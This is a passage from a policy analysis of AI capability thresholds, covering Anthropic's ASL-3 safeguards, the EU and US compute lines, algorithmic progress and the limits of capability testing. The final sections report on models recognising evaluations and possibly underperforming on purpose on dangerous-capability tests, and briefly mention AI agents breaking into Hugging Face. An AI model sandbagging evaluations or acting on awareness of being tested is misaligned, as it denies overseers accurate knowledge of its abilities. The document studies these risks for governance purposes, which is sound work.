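### Why an attainable threshold can still bind

The best reply to the charge that thresholds are too low is that the ASL-3 threshold made Anthropic do something it would not otherwise have done. Karnofsky believes that, without a policy of this kind, Anthropic's models would be easier to jailbreak for help with biological and chemical weapons. In his account, researchers prioritized filters called Constitutional Classifiers largely because the policy created pressure to resist jailbreaks. The policy also gave departments with different priorities a shared goal that the company's leaders had publicly endorsed.

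Anthropic's published report on its ASL-3 safeguards also constrained the company. When staff proposed loosening a filter or granting an exemption, colleagues often pointed out that the company would have to explain the change in the next update. A promise merely to maintain existing protections can therefore keep affecting decisions.

Karnofsky contrasts this with preparations for ASL-4, which people generally understood to require protection against theft by states. He saw no plausible way for Anthropic to reach that standard in the time available without pausing or drastically slowing its work. Staff could try long shots, or make gradual improvements and hope the requirement would not apply soon, and the urgency of the ASL-3 effort disappeared. Karnofsky concludes that targets motivate work best when they are ambitious but achievable.

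This argument is about the safeguards a threshold requires, while the charge that thresholds are too low is about the capability that triggers them. A developer could in principle attach very demanding safeguards to a low threshold. In practice, low thresholds tend to come with lighter safeguards, because the capabilities they mark mostly help weaker attackers. Filters can do much to stop a novice who depends on the model for instructions. Defending against states takes far more, because a state that steals the model's weights can run it without filters.

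Karnofsky has an interest in this conclusion, since it supports replacing firm commitments with achievable goals, as Anthropic did in the February 2026 rewrite. OpenAI introduced comparable biology safeguards two months after Anthropic. That could mean both companies' thresholds worked, or that competition and fear of a scandal would have produced the safeguards anyway. The account of how the threshold changed priorities inside Anthropic is specific enough to count as evidence, but it comes from one participant.

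The security half of ASL-3 was less successful. Some staff thought it required protecting the model weights even from skilled employees with authorized access, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. Others thought it didn't cover such insiders, and Karnofsky thinks the company probably met that standard even without its new limits on how fast data could leave its systems. Even on jailbreaks, the clearest success, he is unsure whether the result was worth all the effort.

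## How did the 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP lines compare with the models of 2023 and 2024?

Government FLOP thresholds are easier to test against the two charges than a developer's description of a dangerous ability, because each is a single number and outsiders can estimate how much computation went into training a model. The United States set its threshold at 10^26 in October 2023, nearly five times the computation used to train OpenAI's GPT-4. Less than six weeks later, EU negotiators agreed on 10^25, about half of what GPT-4 had used.

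### What the two lines do in law

The EU's AI Act reserves its heaviest duties on general-purpose models for those with "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm from the most advanced models or from others with an equivalent impact. Under *Article 51*, a model belongs in this class if it has "high impact capabilities", and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has them. A developer can argue that its model poses no such risk despite its training compute, as *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* explains, and the European Commission can add a model below the threshold because of its abilities or its reach.

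A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the line or learning that a model will reach it, so the notice can be due before training ends. Developers must also test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack. These duties began on 2 August 2025, with special rules for models already on the market. The Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, with fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

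Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, required companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations, including planned ones, along with their protections for the model's weights and its safety test results. It did not restrict what companies could release. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, but state laws such as California's still use the 10^26 figure.

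### The official reasons

The European Commission's Q&A *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* says the 10^25 line is meant to capture the most advanced models. The Act's *Recital 111* defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the best recorded so far, so the best models on the market must qualify. It treats training compute as "one of the relevant approximations" for capability and 10^25 as an initial figure. If the line had been set above GPT-4, no model would have qualified on the day the Act was agreed, unless the Commission had added models by hand.

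The American order gives no reason for 10^26, which was to apply only until the Commerce Department defined its own conditions. The number may have come from a paper on regulating frontier AI, published in July 2023, three months before the order. The paper used 10^26 as its example of a level at which a model might have sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

### Bargaining over the EU figure

The EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold came out of a dispute about whether to regulate these models at all. In November 2023, Germany, France and Italy turned against binding rules and called for self-regulation through a code of conduct. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) attributed the change to pressure from domestic AI companies. The Commission then proposed a compromise that kept stricter rules for more powerful models but weakened the rules overall.

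The three governments were still withholding support at the end of the month, according to Agence Europe's *'AI Act', Spanish Presidency of EU Council fine-tunes its compromise*. Negotiators provisionally settled the question in a 22-hour session on 6 and 7 December, on terms that Agence Europe described as close to the Commission's proposal. By then, the text automatically classified any model above 10^25 FLOP as systemic, according to Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023), which relied on a document seen by Euractiv.

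The talks turned to FLOP late, and the figures under discussion ranged from 10^21 to 10^26. The choice greatly affected how many models would be above the line. The counts below come from *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) and cover "notable" models, meaning those that were widely cited, widely used, expensive or state of the art.

| Possible line | Notable models above it at the end of 2023 |
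|---|---|
| 10^23 | 54 |
| 10^24 | 19 |
| 10^25 | 4 |
| 10^26 | 0 |

Some people thought the negotiators had set the line too high. The law professor Hacker (2023) objected the day after the deal that even models trained with 10^24 FLOP carried safety and cybersecurity risks that should not be left to self-regulation. Lowering the line to 10^24 FLOP would have covered nearly five times as many models.

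None of these accounts explains why negotiators preferred 10^25 to 10^24. The four models above the line that year appear to be GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, Google's Gemini Ultra and Inflection's Inflection-2, all of them American. The 10^25 line spared European developers at first, which fits the pressure Taylor Wessing described, but it also fits the official aim of covering only the most advanced models. In February 2024 the French company Mistral released Mistral Large, and the research institute Epoch AI estimates that training it took 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, slightly above the line.

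### Where the models stood

Developers rarely publish their training compute, so most of the figures below are Epoch AI's estimates.

| Model | Date | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of 10^25 | Multiple of 10^26 | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 2.1 | 0.21 | Outside estimate, from hardware and training time |
| Inflection-2 | November 2023 | 1.0 × 10^25 | 1.0 | 0.10 | Developer's figure |
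| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10^25 | 5.0 | 0.50 | Outside estimate, from test scores and hardware |
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | 1.6 × 10^25 | 1.6 | 0.16 | Outside estimate, from test scores |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 3.8 | 0.38 | Outside calculation, from the model's size and training data |
| Grok-3 | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 46 | 4.6 | Outside estimate, from hardware, training time and the developer's statements |
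| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10^26 | 15 | 1.5 | Outside estimate, speculative |

The estimate for Llama, Meta's open model, is the easiest to check. For each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data, training takes roughly six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model). Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying the three numbers gives about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

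When developers disclose less, Epoch AI estimates a model's training compute from its test scores. On models whose compute it knew, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error of that size could put Claude 3 Opus anywhere from about 0.7 × 10^25 to 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP, so it may not have crossed the EU line. GPT-4's place between the two lines is somewhat more certain. Its true figure would have to be less than half the estimate to fall below the EU line, and nearly five times the estimate to exceed the American one.

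Inflection reported training Inflection-2 with 10^25 FLOP, which is exactly the EU's threshold. The EU's presumption covers only models above that figure, so the developer's rounding could decide whether it applied to Inflection-2.

### How long the gap to 10^26 lasted

GPT-4 was a factor of 4.8 short of 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so the gap should have closed in ln(4.8) / ln(5) = 0.97 years. Epoch AI's range for the growth rate is fourfold to sixfold a year, which gives about 13.5 months at the low end and 10.5 months at the high end.

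By this calculation, a model should have crossed the American line of 10^26 FLOP around March 2024, a year after GPT-4's release and five months after Biden signed the order. The first model known to have crossed it was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, 23 months after GPT-4.

The trend held up better than the prediction. Fivefold annual growth over 23 months multiplies GPT-4's compute by about 22, giving 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, which matches Epoch AI's estimate for Grok-3. The match is partly luck, given the errors in the estimates. No known 2024 release fell between Gemini Ultra's level and 10^26, which suggests that training compute grew in jumps. A smooth growth curve is therefore a poor guide to when the first model will cross a particular line.

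Because of this delay, no publicly known model crossed the American line while the order was in force. Trump revoked the order about four weeks before xAI released Grok-3. But the order also covered planned and ongoing training, and xAI must have done most of Grok-3's training before the revocation. Reports could therefore have been due on Grok-3 and on other models the public did not yet know about.

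Models also crossed the American line of 10^26 FLOP at about the time of the first biology determinations. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which narrowly missed such a determination in February 2025, used about 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate, a third of the line. Claude Opus 4, the first model with ASL-3 protections, is estimated at 1.5 times the line, although Epoch AI thinks it could have used as little as 5 × 10^25. If these estimates are right, a duty to report at 10^26 would have begun at about the generation in which Anthropic could no longer rule out serious help with biological weapons. That is a reasonable placement for a line that officials drew without any such tests, though two models from one company are little evidence.

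### How many models crossed each line

GPT-4 was the only model above 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold, for most of 2023. During 2024, developers announced about two models a month above that threshold, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, and it stopped covering only a handful of models.

| Date | Models above 10^25 | Models above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 4 | 0 |
| End of 2024 | 24 | 0 |
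| April 2025 | About 30 | 2 |
| Mid-2025 | 33 | At least 2 |

These counts are uncertain. In April 2025, Kumar and Manning reported two models above 10^26 FLOP, but on Epoch AI's later list, Grok-3 is the only model above that line released before Claude Opus 4 in May. Epoch AI also names 22 models that it believes are below 10^25 FLOP, though it can't confidently rule out that they are above it.

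Kumar and Manning forecast the counts up to 2028. They assumed that the computation available for AI would grow about fourfold a year and that developers would use 40% of it to train released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% after that. They divided this training computation among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. The table gives their median forecast and the range they think has a 90% chance of containing the true number.

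| End of | Models above 10^25 | Models above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

In the median forecast, the EU line covers 32 new models in 2026, 40 in 2027 and 48 in 2028. If the line instead moved with the largest training run to include every model within a factor of ten of it, it would cover about 15 new models each year.

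Kumar and Manning checked their method against the counts for 2020 to 2023, and every count fell inside the predicted range. This is weak support, because they had fitted the method to data from the same years. Their prediction of 23 models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024 is more encouraging, since Epoch AI had found 24. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) used a different method and reached a similar figure for the American line of 10^26 FLOP, about 30 models by the start of 2027, with 10 in its low scenario and 80 in its high one.

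The number of models with legal duties may be lower than these totals, because some models are sold only in China and it is unclear whether video generators count as general-purpose. It may also be higher, because a company that modifies someone else's model may take on duties of its own, and the forecasts leave out modified versions.

### The forecast against late 2026

Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP stops in mid-2025, so it allows only a rough check of the forecast for the end of 2026. The 33 models on the list had already reached the bottom of the range forecast for the end of 2025. If developers kept adding one and a half to two models a month, as they did in 2024 and early 2025, the total would be 60 to 70 by the end of 2026, a little below the forecast's median of 77 and well inside its range.

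The American line of 10^26 FLOP is harder to assess. Epoch AI estimates that three models exceed it: Grok-3, Claude Opus 4 and Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26. A forum post, *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, guesses that Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 used 10 to 25 times GPT-4's compute, which would put both above the line too. Five models is less than half the forecast's lower bound of 12, but it is a minimum because developers seldom release compute figures and estimates lag behind model releases.

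Actual training runs may also have fallen short of the forecast. Grok 4, from July 2025, was still the largest known training run in September 2026, while Kumar and Manning's median forecast has two models above 10^27 FLOP by the end of that year. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that AI companies were using much of their computing power for experiments, and that Grok 4 was not judged markedly better than smaller models.

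Developers have enough hardware to cross both lines. In December 2025, the largest data center could do more than 20 training runs of GPT-4's size in a month (Lee, 2025, *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*). At 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP each, those runs total at least 4.2 × 10^26 FLOP, so the same site could reach the American line of 10^26 in about a week and the EU line of 10^25 in under a day. The number of models that cross either line now depends mainly on how developers choose to use their computers, including how much they use them for newer training methods that make FLOP a less reliable guide to ability.

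### Were the placements deliberate?

The lines fell where they did partly because both governments used round numbers. GPT-4's estimated compute was between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, so a power-of-ten line near the frontier had to be either about half of GPT-4's level or nearly five times that level. Neither government needed a precise estimate of GPT-4's compute to choose the line it did.

The EU meant its line to catch the leading models of the time, as the official definition requires. Techzine's *EU lets AI developers determine whether to comply with strictest AI Act* reports that, at a briefing in December 2023, the Commission indicated it had chosen the criterion to include important generative models. The Commission denied having particular companies in mind and left companies to judge whether their models were covered. The press had little doubt that GPT-4 was. *Here's how the EU will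 regulate AI tools like OpenAI's ChatGPT* (Deutsch, 2023) opened by reporting that the deal would limit how the advanced ChatGPT model could operate.

OpenAI had crossed the EU's 10^25 line nine months before negotiators agreed on it, and nearly two and a half years before the duties began. Critics who call the line too low are therefore right that it had already been passed, but a line meant for the best existing models could hardly have been set anywhere else. Their criticism gets stronger as more models cross the line, because 60 or 70 models cannot all be among the most advanced in the world, as four plausibly can. The Commission was given the power to raise the threshold for this reason, but the text in force on 27 July 2026 still set it at 10^25.

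The evidence about the American line of 10^26 FLOP is less direct, because no official explained why it was set above every model known at the time. That placement fits the charge that the thresholds come too late. But the order required notice of planned training, which suggests that its drafters wanted to hear about the next generation of models before they existed. For that purpose, a line about one year's growth above the largest known model is sensible. A company planning to cross it would have had to report before training, so the government would have learned of the model well before any customer used it.

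## Does a fixed compute line lose its meaning as training changes?

A compute threshold works as a proxy for ability only while the same amount of training compute produces roughly the same ability. Developers get more ability out of the same compute every year, so a legal threshold set for the models of 2023 gradually comes to correspond to more capable models, even though the number stays the same.

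### Why the same compute buys more

Researchers call this gain algorithmic progress and measure it by how much less training compute a newer model needs to match an older one. The name is a little misleading. Anson Ho argues in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) that much of the gain comes from better data, because developers have replaced raw web pages with filtered and synthetic text aimed at the tasks they care about.

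Distillation, in which a developer trains a small "student" model on the output of a large "teacher", makes the drop in compute especially steep. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with 3% of the training compute. *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, a note by the law firm Fenwick, points out that a student could be nearly as capable as its teacher and still stay under 10^25 FLOP. EU rules narrow this gap by counting the compute a developer uses to generate synthetic data and to fine-tune before release, but the relevant recital does not mention the compute used to train the teacher. Because distillation needs a teacher, it mostly spreads abilities that already exist.

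Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers after its initial training on text (pre-training), can also take the place of a larger training run. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it focused on scaling up reinforcement learning on a smaller model. Models trained this way usually reason at length before they answer, which takes compute every time someone uses them. Current thresholds do not count that compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

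### What 10^25 FLOP bought in 2023 and in 2026

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, merged the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single ability score. GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. They then related ability to compute with a simple formula:

ability = k × ln(training FLOP) + b

Here k is how much ability increases with extra compute, and b reflects the quality of the algorithms and data. Ho and colleagues estimated k at 0.168 from three families of Llama models, each of which Meta trained with one recipe at several sizes. Among leading models, b rose by about 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed ability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

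GPT-4 used about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. By this formula, a model trained in March 2023 with 10^25 FLOP would have scored 1.60 − 0.168 × ln(2.1), or about 1.48. Three more years of progress add 3 × 0.297, which gives 2.37. Ho and colleagues give a range of 0.1 to 0.5 for the yearly gain at fixed compute, so the table also shows both ends.

| Training date and assumed yearly gain | Score of a 10^25 FLOP model | Models with similar scores |
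|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 1.48 | Between Claude 2 (1.40) and GPT-4 (1.60) |
| March 2026, 0.1 a year | 1.78 | GPT-4o (1.77) |
| March 2026, 0.297 a year | 2.37 | Between Claude Opus 4 (2.26) and o4-mini (2.47) |
| March 2026, 0.5 a year | 2.98 | Above GPT-5 (2.65) |

On the central estimate, a model trained in March 2026 with 10^25 FLOP, the EU line, would have slightly more general ability than Claude Opus 4, the first model to get ASL-3 protections. Opus 4 used perhaps fifteen times as much compute. Matching GPT-4 took about 10^23 FLOP, a hundredth of the EU line. These estimates rely on general benchmarks, so they do not show that a model trained with less compute would be equally useful for making a weapon.

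Other estimates of the yearly gain vary a lot. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives three estimates of a factor of three to four, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a range of two to six. Ho's personal best guess in February 2026 was ten, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. The highest estimate, 60, is from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which measures how quickly later models match an existing ability. That rate can't hold for long. Over three years, it would cut the compute needed to match GPT-4 to about 10^20 FLOP, which a single Nvidia A100 chip can do in about four days.

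The usual estimates may also overstate the drift at a fixed compute line. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the progress from 2017 to 2023 to two changes that help more at larger scale: the move to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, and a better balance between model size and training data. In the paper's small experiments, the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Developers gained more from these changes each year because their training runs kept growing, and a model held at 10^25 FLOP would have missed some of that gain. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, and Ho notes in the Epoch AI article that abilities had recently kept improving without much growth in training compute, probably thanks to better data. The central estimate is a reasonable guess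 but could easily be wrong by a large factor.

### Hooker against compute thresholds

Hooker (2024), the best-known critic of compute thresholds, called them "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, written before most of these measurements existed. At the time, Hooker led Cohere For AI, the research lab of a company that builds models, so Cohere had something to lose from such rules.

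Hooker's main objection is that compute predicts ability poorly. Llama-3 8B easily beat Falcon 180B, which has more than twenty times as many parameters. On one public leaderboard, the best score among models of up to 13 billion parameters roughly doubled in two years, from about 39% to 77%. Scaling laws, the formulas that relate compute to performance, forecast how well a model will predict the next word. They are much worse at forecasting when it will acquire a particular skill, which a regulator needs to know to set a compute threshold.

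Hooker also thought the rules were easy to game. A developer could avoid the American order's lower compute line for biological models by keeping biology below half of the training data. Meanwhile, xTrimoPGLM exceeded that line sixfold without a clear increase in risk. Hooker proposed replacing the fixed lines with one that moves each year and combining compute with other measures of risk.

### Heim and Koessler's defence

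In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) accept much of this. Compute correlates with a model's prediction error, prediction error with ability, and ability with risk, but each link is loose, so they call compute "a very crude proxy for risk". They argue that it is still good enough as a first filter for choosing which models regulators should examine more closely, and that capability tests should then determine which safeguards a model needs.

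A first filter has to be easy to apply and available early, and compute is both. A cloud provider can check it without seeing the model. A compute line also leaves out small developers because reaching it is expensive. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting the chips costs about $7 million for 10^25 FLOP and $70 million for 10^26. Regulators use crude filters elsewhere too. The EU's Digital Services Act, for example, requires extra risk assessments from platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

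Hooker and the defenders therefore agree on more than their titles suggest, but they differ on whether the filter will let dangerous models through. Heim and Koessler thought that improvements after pre-training were unlikely to let a model "leapfrog" to the level of models with orders of magnitude more compute. They recommended counting only pre-training compute, because fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total and at most 14%, apart from one small robotics model.

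### What has happened to the two arguments

GPT-5 fits poorly with Heim and Koessler's prediction. It scored 2.65 on Ho and colleagues' scale, against 2.09 for GPT-4.5. With algorithms unchanged, a gain of 0.56 would take about e^(0.56/0.168), or 28, times as much training compute, yet OpenAI used less for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5. Some of the gain came from better data and algorithms and from longer reasoning when in use, so it was not purely a result of post-training. But a compute line drawn between the two models would have missed GPT-5, the stronger one, while covering GPT-4.5. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written when GPT-4 was current, relied on frontier language models consistently being those with the most training compute.

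Hooker's examples mostly compare new small models with old large ones, so they prove less than they seem to. They show that ability per FLOP rises over time, which Heim and Koessler accept. Within each Llama family, whose models shared a training recipe, ability rose steadily with compute. Compute can therefore still roughly sort models that use similar methods at about the same time. Hooker also complained that no existing model was above the American line of 10^26 FLOP, and Grok-3 crossed it about seven months later.

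A model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP that its developer had rated dangerous would be much stronger evidence for Hooker's argument. GPT-5.6 Luna could be one, since it was the cheapest of its family and OpenAI still treated it as High in both biology and cybersecurity. But developers rarely publish training compute, so outsiders can't easily tell whether such a model falls below the line.

Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) surveyed 166 experts in late 2024 for *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*. The experts already disagreed about what role compute thresholds should play, but widely agreed that compute alone should not decide whether a system poses an unacceptable risk. The argument for using compute as a first filter still holds in that limited form, but the filter now needs to be paired with another way to catch the models it misses, which Heim and Koessler had suggested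 adding if compute became a worse guide.

### One line, two errors

A fixed line can cover too many models and still miss dangerous ones. The EU line covered four notable models at the end of 2023 and probably covers 60 to 70 now. Chips also get cheaper. If compute per dollar doubles every 2.1 years, as Heim and Koessler report, a training run that cost $7 million in mid-2024 would have cost about $3.6 million in mid-2026, which many more companies could afford.

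*The Closing Window* (2026) warns that governments must lower a threshold once developers can train catastrophically dangerous models beneath it. Eventually such models might need so little compute that a developer could train them on small, unmonitored clusters or even a single consumer chip, and changing the threshold would no longer help.

Until that point, fixing one error makes the other worse. On the central estimate above, the EU would have had to cut its line about 200-fold by March 2026, to 5 × 10^22 FLOP, to keep it at the same capability level as in 2023. At the end of 2023, 54 notable models were already above 10^23 FLOP, twice that lower line. Heim and Koessler add that a regulator need not lower the line as fast as efficiency improves, since society may get better at defending itself and experience may show that some models are less risky than people feared.

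### Amending the EU figure

The AI Act requires the Commission to amend the 10^25 figure when necessary to "reflect the state of the art", and lists algorithmic improvements as one reason. It doesn't specify whether the figure should rise or fall. Heim and Koessler point out that the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, which suggests a line that rises with the frontier. But a line meant to mark a fixed level of danger would have to fall as better algorithms reduced the compute needed to reach that level.

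The Commission had made no change by the time it gained the power to enforce the rules:

- In February 2026, an internal note listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The note put work on the criteria for systemic risk lower down.
- In April, Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update but that the Commission had not committed to one.
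- In May, the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the Act. It dealt with problems such as missing technical standards, as European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) explains in its updated edition. The amended text of 27 July still had the 10^25 figure.
- On 2 August, the Commission gained powers to evaluate models and restrict access to them, as Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models*, reported.

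The Act's two corrections can make up for some of the drift. A provider's right to rebut the presumption of systemic risk helps when an ordinary model exceeds the line. The Commission's power to designate models below the line matters most for capable models trained with little compute, but it relies on criteria like those the Commission had placed lower on its list, such as whether a model has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Both corrections work one model at a time, so they get slower as the line becomes less accurate.

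### Adding a revenue test

California, New York and Illinois kept the 10^26 figure and added a test of the company's size. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires developers to publish a safety framework if they have crossed 10^26 FLOP and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Smaller developers above the compute line have lighter duties. The compute count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so it covers some of the compute that Heim and Koessler would have left out. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same revenue figure. Illinois's SB 315, a similar law signed in July 2026, will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028.

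A revenue test deals well with falling chip prices, because a university or small company that crosses 10^26 FLOP does not take on the heaviest duties. But revenue does not measure danger, and a well-funded start-up can build a strong model before it sells anything. The test also does not cover capable models below the compute line. Applying the formula from the worked example to 10^26 FLOP gives a score of about 2.75 for March 2026, slightly above that of GPT-5, which OpenAI treated as High in biology. On that estimate, a rich company could train a model as capable as GPT-5 without crossing the states' line.

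California law directs the state's Department of Technology to recommend changes to the law's definitions every year from 2027, though legislators would still have to adopt them.

### A line that follows the frontier

Hooker would focus scrutiny on the top 5 to 10% of models each year, ranked by an index of several measures. The EU uses a similar relative threshold for the risk of poverty, which it defines as income below 60% of the median. Heim and Koessler describe a simpler version, a line set at a tenth of the largest training run to date. This would keep the number of covered models manageable. Kumar and Manning estimate that it would cover about 15 new models a year.

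However, a relative line has no fixed connection to danger. If every leading model could help make a weapon, a model just outside the top group could too. One company's unusually large run would also raise the line for everyone else. The largest known run, xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so the line would now be at 5 × 10^25, five times the EU's figure, although Grok 4 was not clearly better than smaller models. To work out their own obligations, developers would also need to know their rivals' training compute, and companies seldom publish it. Hooker's index does not rely on compute alone, but most of its other measures are available only after training.

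### Rules for companies

Lawmakers could also regulate any company that spends more than a set amount on AI development, instead of using the model as the trigger. The experts Schuett and colleagues consulted generally agreed that not every threshold had to be about a model. The history of the American order provides a good argument for this approach. *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, from the newsletter Hyperdimensional, describes the order's basic aim as getting OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta to talk to the government about their safety plans. A rule that applied to those companies directly would have done this without a FLOP count.

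Company rules would not depend on how a developer divides its compute between pre-training, reinforcement learning and use. They could also cover unreleased models and the way a company runs its own research, which mattered when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. But they would miss a small company that distils a dangerous model from someone else's, and they fit poorly with decentralised training, where many participants contribute hardware and no single company is clearly responsible. A spending line would also need regular updating, because falling costs let a company do more with the same budget. Company rules work best for the few firms at the frontier, and lawmakers would still need another way to deal with developers who catch up with those firms for less money.

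## Can tests show which side of a threshold a model is on?

A FLOP count is a poor guide to what a model can do, so developers have to test whether a model has crossed a dangerous capability threshold. Testing can lead to both charges even when everyone acts in good faith. If a test understates a model's ability, the developer adds safeguards too late. If a test can no longer distinguish models with the ability from models without it, the outcome depends on how the developer's policy treats uncertain cases.

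### Each generation outgrows its tests

Evaluators write tasks that the best current models mostly fail, because a task that every model passes doesn't show which of two models is more capable. The next generation passes more of them, and within a few releases models pass nearly all of them. Replacing the test is slow. To add a task that would take a skilled person a week, someone has to write it, check that a person can solve it and, ideally, pay people to attempt it for comparison.

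A METR test from spring 2026 shows how quickly models can approach a test's maximum score. METR gave models an unpublished machine-learning problem with five key insights to find. Claude Opus 4.6 found two, and Claude Mythos Preview, released two months later, found four, according to the entry *METR* in an unofficial guide to the newer model's system card. The test separated the two models well, but the next model could beat Mythos Preview by only one insight.

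In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to get a quick upper bound on the model's abilities. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model METR had tried could solve, and METR could not set the bound. It still judged that the model probably could not automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. Its reasons included the model's occasional misreading of detailed instructions, its poor choices on an open-ended research task, and a little extra evidence from Anthropic. The judgment may well be right, but the tests alone did not establish it. By November, METR staff were writing in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

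Test results can be too imprecise to show which side of a threshold a model is on, even before the test saturates. METR often reports a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. In November 2025, METR put the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. Anthropic was then using software tasks of two to eight hours to rule out dangerous AI research abilities. If this had been an Anthropic model, the company could have used the same measurement to argue either that the model could do tasks of that length or that it couldn't.

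The effect of a saturated test depends on the burden of proof. Under the cannot-rule-out standard, saturation moves a model over the threshold, perhaps long before the model is dangerous, so the threshold can look too low. Under Anthropic's current policy, saturation changes nothing by itself, so the threshold can seem to take effect too late.

### What a failed test proves

Elicitation means getting the best performance out of a model through better prompts, better tools, repeated attempts or further training. Weak elicitation can hide most of a model's ability. Barnett and Thiergart describe a cybersecurity test on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the flaws of a common memory type. Project Naptime, a Google effort, then gave the same model better software, and it exploited 71% of the flaws in a single attempt and all of them with repeated attempts. If a developer had set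 a threshold at 50%, GPT-4 Turbo would have fallen below or above it depending on which software the test used.

Even with good tools, a test can miss a capability if it allows too few attempts. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of completing an attack each time it tries. An evaluator who allows 20 attempts has a 36% chance of seeing only failures, while an attacker who makes 100 attempts is more than 99% likely to succeed at least once. The number of attempts matters most in hacking, where trying again is easy, and less in a biology laboratory, where a failed attempt can waste weeks.

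A test result is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do. Barnett and Thiergart allow that, for misuse, this may be good enough in principle, provided evaluators are better than attackers at getting dangerous work out of the model. Evaluators can use versions without safety training and can train a model further on the dangerous task. These are large advantages over a novice with an ordinary account, but they disappear if a thief obtains the weights, and a state may have more expertise than the evaluators. The lower-bound problem is thus manageable for thresholds about novices but much worse for thresholds about well-resourced attackers.

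This problem is even worse when the danger is a model acting on its own, because the model might use abilities that no human evaluator found.

### Models that recognise a test

Anthropic's figures suggest that evaluation awareness, a model's ability to notice that it is being tested, is growing. The company reviews transcripts of its behavioural audits with tools that read a model's internal activity, and scores from 1 to 10 how much a sense of being tested shaped the model's behaviour. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) points out that Claude Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or higher in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In the same post, cheema criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of the direction or size of this awareness's effect on the model's behaviour.

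Those audits concern how a model behaves, while capability thresholds concern what it can do. The same worry applies if a model deliberately does badly on a test of a dangerous ability. METR (2026) warned in February that capable models may hold back their performance, and improved the monitors it uses to catch cheating and deliberate underperformance. Further training can force a model to show an ability when humans have examples to train on, such as known software flaws. Barnett and Thiergart note that this fails for abilities humans can't demonstrate, because there are no examples.

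There is good evidence that models recognise tests, but none of these sources contains evidence that any model has hidden a dangerous ability from a threshold test. If a model did this, the developer would see a reassuring score and the threshold would trigger too late.

### Claude Opus 4.6 and a survey of sixteen people

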